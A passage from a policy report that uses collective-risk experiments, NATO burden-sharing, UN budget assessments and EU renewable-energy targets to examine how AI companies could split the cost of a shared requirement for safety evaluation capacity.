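| Target | Average cost of withholding one chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
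|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the calculation predicts. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and should not count as a replication.

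The Perth experiment is a more independent test. When the target was equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $240, groups had an average 42 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 90 per cent when they knew it was $120. So uncertainty did less damage over ten rounds than in the German experiments, where players contributed only once. Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups halfway through that the range had narrowed. A range of $84 to $156 did not help, but a range of $108 to $132 raised the chance of success to 61 per cent and significantly increased later contributions. With only ten groups per treatment, the rise in success could still be due to chance.

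Even these better-informed groups tended to aim for the middle of the range. A contribution of $22 per player, $2 more than an equal share of $120, would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups reached that level.

Nobody knows how much safety work AI companies must do to prevent a catastrophe, so without a legal target they are in the same position as the players who faced an uncertain one. A legislature could change their incentives by writing a definite number into law and penalising every company if the industry missed it. The target would stay uncertain if the law instead required "adequate" evaluation capacity and a regulator decided afterwards what was adequate. A definite number could still be too low, and the experiments suggest that companies would then stop at or near it.

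### Grading one another's pledges

Under pledge and review, members choose their own contributions and then examine one another's. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this with 39 groups of five students. Each player could give up to five chips costing €0.10 each and 15 costing €1 each, and again every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the risk of this loss by two percentage points, so 100 chips eliminated it.

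Above 50 chips, an expensive chip was therefore worth €0.45 to the player who bought it (€0.05 in returns and €0.40 in reduced risk) and €2.25 to the group. Since it cost €1, each purchase benefited the group as a whole but left the buyer worse off.

Players first chose a group target, then made pledges, then contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, they also graded each other, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades ran from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), as in German schools, and did not affect anyone's earnings.

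Review raised pledges in all three treatments, though the increase was not always clearly significant, and it significantly raised group targets in two. It had much less effect on contributions. When players graded each other before or between the contribution stages, contributions were not significantly higher than without grades. When they graded at the end, contributions were 19 per cent higher and the average risk of loss fell from 84 to 62 per cent, but this result was only borderline significant (p = 0.112). If the effect is real, players were willing to pay something to avoid a bad grade that would come after all contributions were made.

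When players had only pledges to judge, they gave better grades to those who promised more. At the end, when they could also see contributions, players who had promised more got worse grades than those who had contributed the same amount but promised less. This suggests that a public ranking of AI companies should grade what they deliver. Companies should not grade themselves, because the players who did so were too generous. At the end, they gave themselves an average of 2.4, while the others gave them 3.6 (lower is better).

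Grades also failed to stop free riding, defined here as giving five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had one free rider in total, while the six that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.66 each. Free riders lowered the group's total by more than the chips they withheld, because the other players gave less in the second stage after seeing the free riding.

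### Refunds, minimum contributions and sanctions

The failing groups in Tavoni's unequal treatments contributed €93 on average and got nothing for it. A refund rule would return contributions whenever a group missed its target. Suppose a player has paid €20 of a €40 endowment, the group fails, and there is a 50 per cent risk of losing whatever the player still has. Without a refund, the player keeps €10 on average. With a refund, the player has €40 at risk and keeps €20 on average, the same as a player who never paid. R. Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker found in 1989 that this kind of guarantee helped groups reach a target. It removes the fear of paying for nothing, but players can still hope that others will pay for them.

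AI companies could apply the same idea to money by paying into an account that releases the funds only when pledges reach the total. But it would not work for an evaluator's time, because time already spent on testing can't be returned.

A minimum contribution limits how much any one player can withhold. In the 2012 experiment with an uncertain target and a known loss, 30 per cent of players gave nothing. If each of them had been required to give ten chips and nobody else had cut back, the average group total would have risen from 77 to about 107. That is barely above the lowest possible target of 100, so groups would still have had only about a 7 per cent chance of success. Players could also have met this minimum with their cheap chips alone. A minimum for AI companies could similarly fail if it covered only work they find easy.

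Sanctions reduce what players gain by holding back. In the same game, withholding an expensive chip saves €0.95 and costs €0.15 in added risk, so a fine of more than €0.80 for each missing chip would make withholding unprofitable. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that players will spend their own money to punish free riders, and that contributions rise when they can.

In a laboratory experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied agreements that make cooperation on trade conditional on contributions to a shared good. This link sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how much players gained from trade compared with the shared good. Players who fail to agree about the shared good can lose the benefits of trade as well. AI companies would run a similar risk if they stopped sharing information about security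 flaws with a company that had not contributed its share.

Groups can also set a target for the halfway point. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski and others in which this modestly improved the chance of reaching the final target. An industry that had to supply 400 evaluators in four years could set a target for the second year, when it would still have time to make up a shortfall.

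Players can also decide in advance how they will respond to one another. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, people set the parameters of a simple program that contributed for them, and some could revise it before playing again. According to the paper, earlier experiments had found that delegation could help groups coordinate. A gap-filling rule is similar because a company commits before knowing what the others will provide.

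### What people call a fair share

After the game, Tavoni and colleagues asked players in the unequal groups whether the rich should have contributed more in the rounds where they had a choice. Ninety per cent of the poor players agreed, compared with 62 per cent of the rich. The computer had assigned these roles at random, so the players' circumstances in the game probably explain most of the difference. Rich players agreed more often in successful groups (75 per cent) than in failing ones (53 per cent), although the result may have influenced their answers.

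In *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues asked players before the game what contributions they considered fair. They recruited 240 people online and put them in groups of four, with two players starting with £20 and two with £10. Each group had to raise £30, half of its total wealth, or face a 50 per cent risk of losing what was left. If everyone had contributed what they considered fair, the groups would have missed the target.

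The poorer players also gave a larger proportion of their money than the richer ones, especially in successful groups. This would happen under an equal split, because £7.50 is 75 per cent of a poor player's money but 37.5 per cent of a rich player's. It made little difference whether players got their money by luck or through their score in an arithmetic task. The higher contributions of the rich in Tavoni's successful groups may therefore have depended on the poor having already paid.

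Professional negotiators appear to have the same bias. Andreas Lange and colleagues surveyed people involved in climate policy worldwide and found that cost to a country largely explains which fairness principles it supports. If AI companies behave similarly, OpenAI will argue for dividing safety costs by revenue and Anthropic will argue for dividing them by computing power, since each would probably pay less that way.

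The public also cares how countries divide costs. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary climate agreements. Respondents favoured agreements that cost less, included more countries, followed a well-known fairness principle and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. A rule that voters recognise as fair may therefore be easier to pass, even if another would cost slightly less overall.

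No published survey appears to have asked how companies should divide the cost of AI safety. Such a survey should ask some respondents about the principles alone and also tell others which companies would pay more under each one. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much support for a principle depends on who benefits from it.

### From student groups to AI companies

Most of these players were students playing for small sums. In Perth, the average payment was $20.15, including $10 for turning up. Most treatments had only ten groups, so the success rates are imprecise. Small stakes matter less for comparisons within an experiment, because students with known and uncertain targets played for similar amounts. The best-supported result here is that uncertainty about the target hurts cooperation, since it appeared in Germany and Australia, and in games with one round and with ten.

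The small number of frontier AI companies should make cooperation easier. Barrett and Dannenberg write that the incentive to free ride generally grows with group size, and their groups of five or ten players are close in number to the frontier companies. However, the players were not business rivals, so the experiments leave out the extra reason competition gives AI companies to contribute less.

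The players in most of these games also suffered the loss themselves, whereas an AI accident might mainly harm the public. The experiments with a known target are therefore better evidence of how companies would respond to a law with a reliable penalty than of how they would respond to fear of an accident.

Companies also have more time to build a reputation than players in an experiment. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* describes a game with one round per day for 28 days, but players joined new random groups each day. The same few AI companies will deal with one another for years, which gives them more reason to keep promises if the others can see whether they do.

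A company's negotiators also act on behalf of others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), representatives contributed for their groups, which could re-elect them or vote them out. People chose representatives who used extortion, pushing the other side to cooperate while keeping more of the gain. Executives who answer to shareholders may face similar pressure to meet the industry's total by getting competitors to contribute more.

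Companies may also be less generous than students. In the 2012 games with an uncertain target, players who cared only about their own earnings would have given nothing, yet groups contributed nearly 80 chips on average. Many players gave exactly the ten cheap chips. AI companies might likewise provide inexpensive help, such as free use of their models, without a rule requiring it, but the students' behaviour gives little reason to expect companies to volunteer more expensive help.

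## Military alliances

NATO, the military alliance of North American and European countries, has divided a shared burden among its members since 1949. Its 32 members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They divide the burden in three ways at once, which makes it possible to compare the methods within the same group.

| | Common funding | Spending guideline | Defence planning |
|---|---|---|---|
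| What members agree on | A total budget and each ally's percentage of it | A percentage of each ally's GDP (yearly output) | The forces needed in total and each ally's part |
| What an ally provides | Money paid to NATO | Money spent on its own defence | Brigades, ships, air defence units |
| Size in 2026 | €5.3 billion | About $1.48 trillion | Not published |

### Common funding

NATO allies jointly fund three budgets. SIPRI's *NATO's direct funding arrangements* explains that the civil budget funds NATO's headquarters and the military budget funds its command structure. The third, the Security Investment Programme, pays for shared facilities. Allies agree on a ceiling, and a formula divides it into an assessed contribution for each ally. In July 2026, NATO approved a funding plan for 2027 to 2031 (NATO, 2026). E&E News' *NATO seals €27B overhaul of Cold War-era fuel network* puts the budget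 for 2027 at up to €6.5 billion.

The United States pays about 14.9 per cent of NATO's common funding under a formula based on gross national income, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) by the Washington think tank CSIS. A split proportional to income would charge it far more, since NATO's spending figures imply that the American economy makes up about half of the alliance's combined GDP. The formula in effect caps the largest member's share at a low level. Allies negotiated part of this reduction in 2019 under pressure from President Trump. According to SIPRI, they cut the American share from around 22 to around 16 per cent, the same as Germany's, and most European allies and Canada paid more.

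In 2025 the allies' common budgets came to about $5.2 billion, less than 0.4 per cent of their defence spending. Six percentage points of those budgets is roughly $310 million a year, while the United States spent $838 billion on its own military. A formula is probably easier to agree on when so little money is at stake.

Even an assessed contribution depends on the member's willingness to pay. In June 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that his country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other allies met their spending targets. CSIS thinks he may have meant common funding. If the United States paid nothing towards it, each of the other members would have to pay about 18 per cent more to keep the budgets the same size.

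### A percentage for each ally

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that every ally should spend 2 per cent of its GDP on defence. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, heads of government repeated the figure at a summit in Wales and promised to "aim to move towards" it by 2024. They also agreed to devote a fifth of their defence spending to major equipment.

This guideline binds each ally separately and doesn't set a total. The table combines counts from CSIS with counts from *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian think tank. The counts exclude Iceland because it has no armed forces.

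| Year | Allies spending at least 2% |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 27 |
| 2022 | 7 of 29 |
| 2025, first estimate | 31 of 31 |
| 2025, revised in July 2026 | 28 of 31 |
| 2026, estimate | 30 of 31 |

NATO's first estimate of defence spending for 2025 relied on what allies planned to spend. The German broadcaster DW noticed that ten of them had filed figures between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent of GDP. Three of them fell below the 2 per cent target once NATO had data on actual spending: Czechia at 1.86 per cent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48. A regulator that relied on AI companies' forecasts could also record full compliance a few months too early.

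At The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies committed to spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related purposes by 2035 (NATO, 2025). At least 3.5 per cent must go to core defence. Up to 1.5 per cent can go to related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the defence industry. Allies must submit annual plans showing "a credible, incremental path" to the core target, which the Wales agreement did not require. They will review the trajectory and balance of spending in 2029.

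Spain obtained an exemption. If the allies had been dividing a fixed total, Spain's shortfall would have been an orphan share for the other 31 to cover. Under a percentage rule, the alliance's total is smaller and no other ally owes more.

The European allies and Canada expect to spend $634 billion on core defence in 2026, or 2.53 per cent of their GDP, according to ICDS. To reach 3.5 per cent at this year's GDP, they would have to spend about $877 billion, some $243 billion more a year. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece should exceed 3.5 per cent this year, while ten allies will be only slightly above 2 per cent.

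The next summit, in Ankara in July 2026, was supposed to show how the other allies would reach the new spending targets. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026) notes that Secretary General Mark Rutte had acknowledged reports that Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom had no plans in place to do so. The day before the summit opened, he demanded "clear, concrete and credible plans", as PBS News' *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets* (2026) reports. Afterwards he announced that investment was "already measuring 4%" of GDP, according to Tekin (2026), in *NATO summit in Ankara 'tremendously successful,' says alliance chief*. Outsiders can't check this figure, because core spending across the alliance is a little under 3 per cent and NATO's official figures leave out the related spending that would have to make up the rest.

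In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), allies also pledge €70 billion in military support for Ukraine in 2026 and at least as much in 2027, without setting each ally's share. Rutte had wanted each ally to give 0.25 per cent of its GDP. Ukrinform's *Five NATO countries reject Rutte's plan for 0.25% GDP military aid*, relaying another outlet's report, names the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Italy and Canada as the countries that blocked this rule. At least seven allies supported it, all of which already gave more than 0.25 per cent and so would have paid nothing extra. The United Kingdom, which had pledged about 0.1 per cent, would have had to more than double its aid. Since NATO decides unanimously, any one country that expected to lose from the rule could have stopped it.

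### Dividing up the forces

NATO's defence planning process starts from what the alliance needs to be able to do. It is the closest match to an aggregate requirement for evaluation capacity, because it covers many kinds of resource that cannot replace one another. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *NATO Defence Planning Process (NDPP) and Capability Targets (CT)* describes a four-year cycle in five steps:

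1. Allies issue political guidance on the missions they want to be able to carry out.
2. NATO's two strategic commands work out the minimum forces and equipment these missions require.
3. NATO apportions the requirements among the allies as capability targets, for up to six years ahead and for seven to nineteen years ahead.
4. NATO staff help the allies to implement their targets.
5. NATO reviews their progress.

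The third step is the division rule. Allied Command Transformation, which develops NATO's future forces, uses judgement rather than a formula to draft a package of targets for each ally, on the principle of "fair burden-sharing and reasonable challenge". Fair burden-sharing presumably means asking more of richer allies. A reasonable challenge should stretch an ally without demanding more than it could manage. This protects small members from impossible targets and stops large ones from choosing easy ones. The command consults each ally, then all the allies review the packages together before the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, adopts them. By convention, an ally cannot veto its own package if all the others support it, so it has less power here than the five opponents of the Ukraine rule had.

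Until the 2010s, this process regularly left a pledge gap because allies declined to take up some of the requirements. Defense One (2021) reports that the 2014–2018 cycle was the first since the end of the Cold War in which they took up all of them.

However, an ally can accept a target without supplying the forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, NATO officials reportedly judged in 2024 that allies could provide no more than 5 per cent of the air defences needed to protect Central and Eastern Europe from a full-scale attack. Part of this shortfall exists because allies haven't delivered what they agreed to, and part because the requirement grew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the alliance wrote much more demanding defence plans. The public figures don't show how large each part is.

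The targets ministers agreed in June 2025 follow from those plans and include a fivefold increase in air defence. NATO also lists long-range weapons, logistics and large land formations among its top priorities. Lapsley and Vandier (2025), in *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, credit the process with the most consequential shift in European and Canadian defence in two generations. Both are senior NATO officials responsible for the process, so they have an interest in its success.

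A year later, in May 2026, the United States, NATO's largest member, told its allies that it would commit fewer forces to the NATO Force Model, the pool of forces that NATO's top commander can count on in a crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reductions could include half the American strategic bombers in the pool, a third of the fighter jets and all the submarines. The American plan requires European allies to take over conventional defence significantly faster, according to *NATO 3.0* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW.

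NATO had no rule for deciding who would replace these forces, so it asked for volunteers. Its commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, said that Canada and the European allies could soon provide more aircraft and naval vessels (Military Times, *US tells Europe, Canada to boost NATO air and naval forces*, 2026). Rutte said efforts to fill the gap looked "very good" (Vandiver, 2026), and a NATO official said the alliance could manage the change without a significant gap (UK Defence Journal, *Europe to backfill as US trims NATO force pledges*). Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service doubt this, especially for submarines and bombers, which other allies could not replace quickly.

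Allies had a reason to volunteer because those that offered more expected more say, according to one NATO official in RUSI's *As US Scales Back Forces Earmarked for NATO, Opportunity Opens for Europe*. AI companies that supplied more evaluators might likewise expect more influence over the evaluations, but that influence would be dangerous because the evaluators are supposed to be independent of the companies.

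A regulator could copy the first three steps fairly directly. It could decide which dangerous abilities someone must be able to test for, work out how many teams, how much computing power and what model access this takes, and give each company a separate target for each resource. It could not copy the timetable, because a requirement written four years ago would predate almost every model that evaluators now test.

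### Whether large allies carry too much

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that the largest member of an alliance would bear a disproportionate share of the burden, and tested this on NATO's figures for 1964. They ranked 14 allies by national income and by the percentage of that income spent on defence. The larger allies tended to spend a larger percentage, and the correlation was statistically significant. They did not find this pattern for military infrastructure, which the allies funded jointly in agreed percentages. This fits their argument that sharing the cost of each additional unit removes the imbalance.

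The relationship later weakened, which Todd Sandler and John Forbes attributed in 1980 to a change of strategy in the late 1960s. Until then NATO had relied mainly on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected every ally at once. The new strategy gave more weight to conventional forces, and a brigade that guards one border cannot guard another at the same time. Each ally therefore gained more from its own spending and could rely less on the United States.

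Sandler and James Murdoch found no significant link between size and burden in the 1990s, but Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu later found signs that it had returned after 2004. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) instead estimated how each ally's spending responded to changes in American spending. They found widespread free riding, but it was no worse among the smallest allies than among the medium-sized ones.

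None of these tests is conclusive. A ranking of 14 countries can change a lot when two or three of them change their budgets. An ally may also spend little because it feels safe, not because it expects others to pay. The United States also keeps forces in Asia, so some of its spending does little for Europe.

Recent figures for the allies that spend the largest share of GDP on defence fit the size prediction poorly. In 2025 Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark and Norway all spent a larger share than the United States, according to DW, and none of them is among the alliance's largest economies. The United States, with about half of the allies' combined GDP, still accounted for 59 per cent of their total spending, down from almost 70 per cent in 2021.

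### Targets, war and American pressure

Russia's war and pressure from Washington could explain much of the rise in spending without any guideline. The 2 per cent guideline was eight years old when Russia annexed Crimea, and only three allies met it, although a financial crisis had also squeezed budgets during those years. CSIS calculates that real spending by European allies and Canada rose by 33 per cent between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 per cent between 2022 and 2025. That is about 3.6 per cent a year before the full-scale invasion and 15.5 per cent a year after it. The guideline stayed at 2 per cent throughout, so it cannot explain the acceleration.

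The Hague commitment came too late to explain much of the rise in spending either. Spending rose by nearly 20 per cent in 2025, but most governments had adopted that year's budget before the June summit, and DW reports a similar increase for 2024. Growth should slow to around 10 per cent in 2026, the first full year under the new target.

Differences in spending among allies also suggest that the threat matters more than the guideline. All allies were subject to the same guideline, but Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, now spend between 4.7 and 5.3 per cent of GDP. Spain and Portugal, which are much farther from Russia, reported barely 2 per cent in 2025.

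But fear of Russia would not lead ten countries to report figures within 0.05 percentage points of the same round number. The guideline seems to have led reluctant allies to meet it, or at least to report that they had, while the threat led others to far exceed it. If AI companies respond similarly, a numerical requirement would mainly affect those that would otherwise do least, and few would exceed it without some other reason.

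The effect of American pressure is harder to isolate because it reached every ally at once and grew during the same years as the threat. For example, Defense One asks whether Trump's repeated criticism of allies produced the success of the 2014–18 planning cycle, but the cycle began in the year of the Crimean annexation, almost three years before he took office. Deni's study of the planning process, *Security Threats, American Pressure, and the Role of Key Personnel*, names both causes in its title and adds a third, the individuals involved. Becker studies how far the process turns political will into money and forces, and argues that national and regional economic conditions shape strategy, not the other way around.

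The United States is now withdrawing forces as well as complaining, which puts much stronger pressure on its allies. Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts that the smaller members will spend more in response, and they may be doing so. The withdrawal could also leave the alliance weaker for years, because allies can raise their budgets much faster than they can build submarines.

### Money counted and forces provided

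A spending target measures an input, so two allies that each spend 2 per cent of GDP can end up with very different forces. NATO's definition of defence spending includes soldiers' pensions, and research and development on projects that never lead to production. ICDS lists a joint European combat aircraft and a German frigate among major projects that governments have recently cancelled. Any money they spent developing these still counts. Military aid to Ukraine also counts, and while it may make the allies safer, it does not provide the brigades in NATO's plans.

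The guideline on equipment partly corrects for this. CSIS finds that allies spent an average of 13 per cent of their defence budgets on equipment in 2014 and nearly 32 per cent in 2025. But an ally can meet one guideline and miss the other. Norway spends over 3 per cent of its GDP on defence, yet it is the only ally that ICDS expects to miss the equipment guideline in 2026. Spending on equipment also doesn't provide forces until factories can deliver, and the Congressional Research Service reports warnings that building production capacity could take time.

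Even military spending is hard to measure consistently. Members other than the United States accounted for 40.7 per cent of the alliance's 2025 spending according to NATO, but 35 per cent according to Janes, a defence intelligence company.

An article in War on the Rocks defends the 2 per cent guideline by arguing that what a country gets depends a lot on what it pays. That is reasonable up to a point, because an ally that spends very little cannot meet ambitious capability targets. Spending figures are also public, unlike each ally's full list of targets, so journalists and voters can use them to press governments. NATO now uses both measures, since the 3.5 per cent is meant to pay for the capability targets.

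A law that required AI companies to spend 2 per cent of their revenue on safety would have the same weakness. A company could meet the requirement by counting abandoned research projects and higher salaries for existing staff, without letting any more evaluators test its models. A regulator could use the percentage to check whether a company was spending enough, but it would also need to count the available qualified evaluators and the days they had with each model.

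## International agreements

Countries also divide totals for purposes other than defence, and their agreements differ in how firmly they fix each country's share. The United Nations bills each member for its share. The European Union has a formula for dividing its renewable energy target, but lets each country choose its contribution. The governments that promised $100 billion a year in climate finance never agreed how to divide it, and the organisers of a Covid-19 programme calculated shares that no country was obliged to pay.

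### The United Nations budget

The UN Charter requires members to bear the organisation's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly", a clause quoted in the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. The Assembly approves a total, which was $3.45 billion for the regular budget in 2026. A list of percentages called the scale of assessments then turns the total into a bill for each of the 193 members. The UN General Assembly resolution for 2025 to 2027 keeps a method with four main steps:

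1. The UN averages each country's gross national income over recent years and converts it to dollars.
2. For countries below the high-income level, it subtracts an eighth of their foreign debt, as if they were repaying it over eight years.
3. If a country's income per person is below the world average, the UN reduces its income further, by 80 per cent of the percentage by which it falls short. Countries above the average make up the difference.
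4. No country pays less than 0.001 per cent of the budget or more than 22 per cent. The least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent.

Suppose a country has an income of $100 billion and a foreign debt of $40 billion. The second step reduces the income used in the calculation to $95 billion. If its income per person is then half the world average, the third step reduces that figure by 40 per cent, to $57 billion. The country pays as if its economy were a little over half its real size.

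The floor is about $34,500 a year. The ceiling limits only the share of the United States, which has about a quarter of the world's income and owes 22 per cent of the budget, or roughly $760 million. China owes 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

The ceiling on any one country's share of UN dues was 25 per cent until December 2000, when the UN agreed to lower it to 22 per cent. The United States, the largest contributor, had used its unpaid bills to bargain for the cut, with Congress making the payment of about $1 billion in old debts depend on a lower share. The change left about $35 million a year for other members to pay. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seals Deal to Cut Share of U.N. Dues* (2000) reports that the media owner Ted Turner offered to cover the first year. After that, the other members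 had to pay the difference permanently. Japan and Russia offered to help with costs that would otherwise have fallen on 18 developing countries.

### When members do not pay

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes at least as much as it was billed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if the country fell behind for reasons beyond its control. The human rights organisation ISHR lists Afghanistan, Bolivia, Venezuela, and São Tomé and Príncipe as owing this much. São Tomé and Príncipe has an exception and can still vote.

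The penalty works slowly, because a country can skip a whole year's bill and lose nothing. It can also stay below the limit by paying part of an old bill whenever its debt gets close. The blogger casquebleu calculates in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* that the American debt in September 2025 was slightly too small for the United States to lose its vote in 2026. Even without that vote, the United States would have kept its seat and veto in the Security Council.

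The United States paid no dues in 2025, according to a UN official cited in The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says* (2026). The UN ended that year with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid regular dues, more than double the amount a year earlier. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that cash could run out by July.

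| Date | Regular dues owed by all members | Owed by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $1.87 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.8 billion | $2.04 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.46 billion | $1.31 billion |

The figures for the first two dates come from the United Nations, and those for the third come from Legis1 and Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Debts are high in April because the UN sends its bills in January and many countries pay in instalments.

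By the end of September 2026, 141 of the UN's 193 members had paid their regular dues in full, five more than a year earlier. Catherine Pollard, the official in charge of UN management, expected to collect 91.1 per cent of the year's dues, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). But the UN has little to fall back on when a large payment is missing, because it cannot borrow commercially and has nearly used up its reserves, according to The National's *UN member states approve budget reform to ease ‘Kafkaesque’ cash crisis* (2026). At the start of July, it expected its cash for the regular budget to last until the end of August. In September, China paid $641 million and the United States paid $725 million, close to the full US bill for a year.

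The United States disagrees with the UN about the American share of the separate peacekeeping budget. The UN assigns the United States 26.15 per cent, but a law that Congress passed in 1994 limits payments to 25 per cent. Legis1, summarising a Congressional Research Service report, names this difference as a cause of the accumulated debt. The difference is only about $60 million on a year's peacekeeping bills of $5.3 billion, while the American peacekeeping debt grew from $1.8 billion in January 2026 to $2.95 billion in September. Most of that growth must therefore come from money the government withheld for other reasons.

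### A rule that made the shortage worse

The UN's accounting rules added to the damage. For 75 years, they required the UN to credit unspent money against members' later bills, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it.

When the UN credits unspent money to its members, one member's unpaid share grows into a much larger shortfall. Suppose the budget is 100 every year, and a member that owes 22 per cent never pays, while the others pay every bill in full. In the first year the UN collects and spends 78, so its books show 22 unspent. If it credits that 22 to members the next year, it bills them only 78 and collects about 61. The year after that, it collects about 47. Real credits arrive after a longer delay, but the cash shrinks in the same way.

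At the end of June 2026, the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial of a different rule on its budget committee's recommendation (UN News, 2026). The UN will return unspent money only if it received that money. In the example, it would collect 78 every year. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that the old rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027 and peacekeeping another $900 million that July. The new rule stops the shortfall from compounding but doesn't require anyone to replace the missing 22.

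UN members have instead reduced the total budget. The 2026 budget is $270 million smaller than the 2025 one and pays for almost 19 per cent fewer posts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. A smaller budget is easier to collect, so the percentage of dues collected could rise while the UN does less. If some AI companies refused to pay their shares of a safety fund, a regulator could hide the failure in the same way by lowering the total to match what it had collected.

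An assessed contribution still has an advantage over a voluntary one, because a government that refuses to pay continues to owe the money. The Clinton administration and Congress settled old debts in the 2000 deal, and the Trump administration made a large payment in September 2026 after paying nothing the year before. A regulator would also have more power over an AI company than the UN has over the United States, because the regulator could charge interest, go to court or withdraw a licence.

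### From national targets to a European one

In 2009 the European Union decided that renewable sources should provide 20 per cent of its energy by 2020, and gave each member a binding target. Each target was the country's share in 2005 plus 5.5 percentage points and an amount that depended on its income per person. The targets ranged from 10 per cent for Malta to 49 per cent for Sweden. Countries that fell short could buy surplus from others, as the Netherlands did from Denmark. The EU reached 22 per cent in 2020, and only France missed its target, with 19 per cent instead of 23.

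For 2030, the EU switched to a renewable energy target of 32 per cent that bound only the Union as a whole. Britain, then still a member, and several other countries had wanted to be free to cut emissions by other means, such as nuclear power. Each country would announce its own contribution in a national plan. The requirement is strictly aggregate, so if every country does what it announced and the EU still misses the target, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has no particular country to take to court.

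*Regulation (EU) 2018/1999 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which governs the plans, partly makes up for this with a reference formula. The formula starts from a country's binding target for 2020 and divides the increase that the EU needs into four parts. For a European target of 32 per cent, that increase is 12 percentage points.

| Part of the formula | Portion of the increase | Points added for an average country |
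|---|---|---|
| Flat rate, the same for everyone | 30% | 3.6 |
| Income per person | 30% | 3.6 |
| Potential for cheap renewable energy | 30% | 3.6 |
| Electricity links to other countries | 10% | 1.2 |

A country with half the average income per person would add about 1.8 points for the second part instead of 3.6. The formula also limits how much a very rich or very well-connected country must add. It uses fixed weights to combine equal obligations, ability to pay and low cost.

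No country has to follow the formula. But when the national contributions add up to less than the European target, the Commission uses the formula to decide which countries should raise theirs. A country must take the Commission's recommendation into account and publicly give its reasons if it does not follow it. If the final plans still fall short, the Commission can propose new measures for the whole EU.

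The regulation has separate rules for countries that do not deliver what they promised. Each country should have made 18 per cent of its planned increase by 2022, 43 per cent by 2025 and 65 per cent by 2027. A country with a target of 20 per cent for 2020 that promised 40 per cent for 2030 should reach 23.6 per cent in 2022, 28.6 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in 2027. If the EU as a whole falls behind, any country below its own reference point must take additional measures within a year. It can build more at home, or pay into a fund that supports renewable projects elsewhere and receive credit for some of the energy. Luxembourg was the first to pay into the fund, which supported solar projects in Finland.

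These rules require countries that broke their promises to act before those that kept them, as a fair rule for filling the gap should. They work less well for countries that promised too little, because those countries' reference points are also low.

### The gap in the national plans

The Commission has compared the national plans with the European target four times.

| Plans | EU target for 2030 | Sum of national contributions | Pledge gap |
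|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts, 2019 | 32% | 30.4 to 31.9% | 0.1 to 1.6 points |
| Final plans, 2020 | 32% | 33.1 to 33.7% | None |
| Updated drafts, 2023 | 42.5% | 38.6 to 39.3% | 3.2 to 3.9 points |
| Updated final plans, 2025 | 42.5% | About 41% | About 1.5 points |

The European Commission had to do some guesswork even to add up the first drafts. It weighted each country's renewable share by its energy consumption, so one more percentage point in Germany counted far more than one in Malta. When it needed to replace a country's own figure, it calculated a cautious estimate from existing projections and an optimistic one that assumed the country would follow the reference formula. Almost the whole gap in 2019 therefore depended on whether countries with unclear plans would follow the formula, which was not binding.

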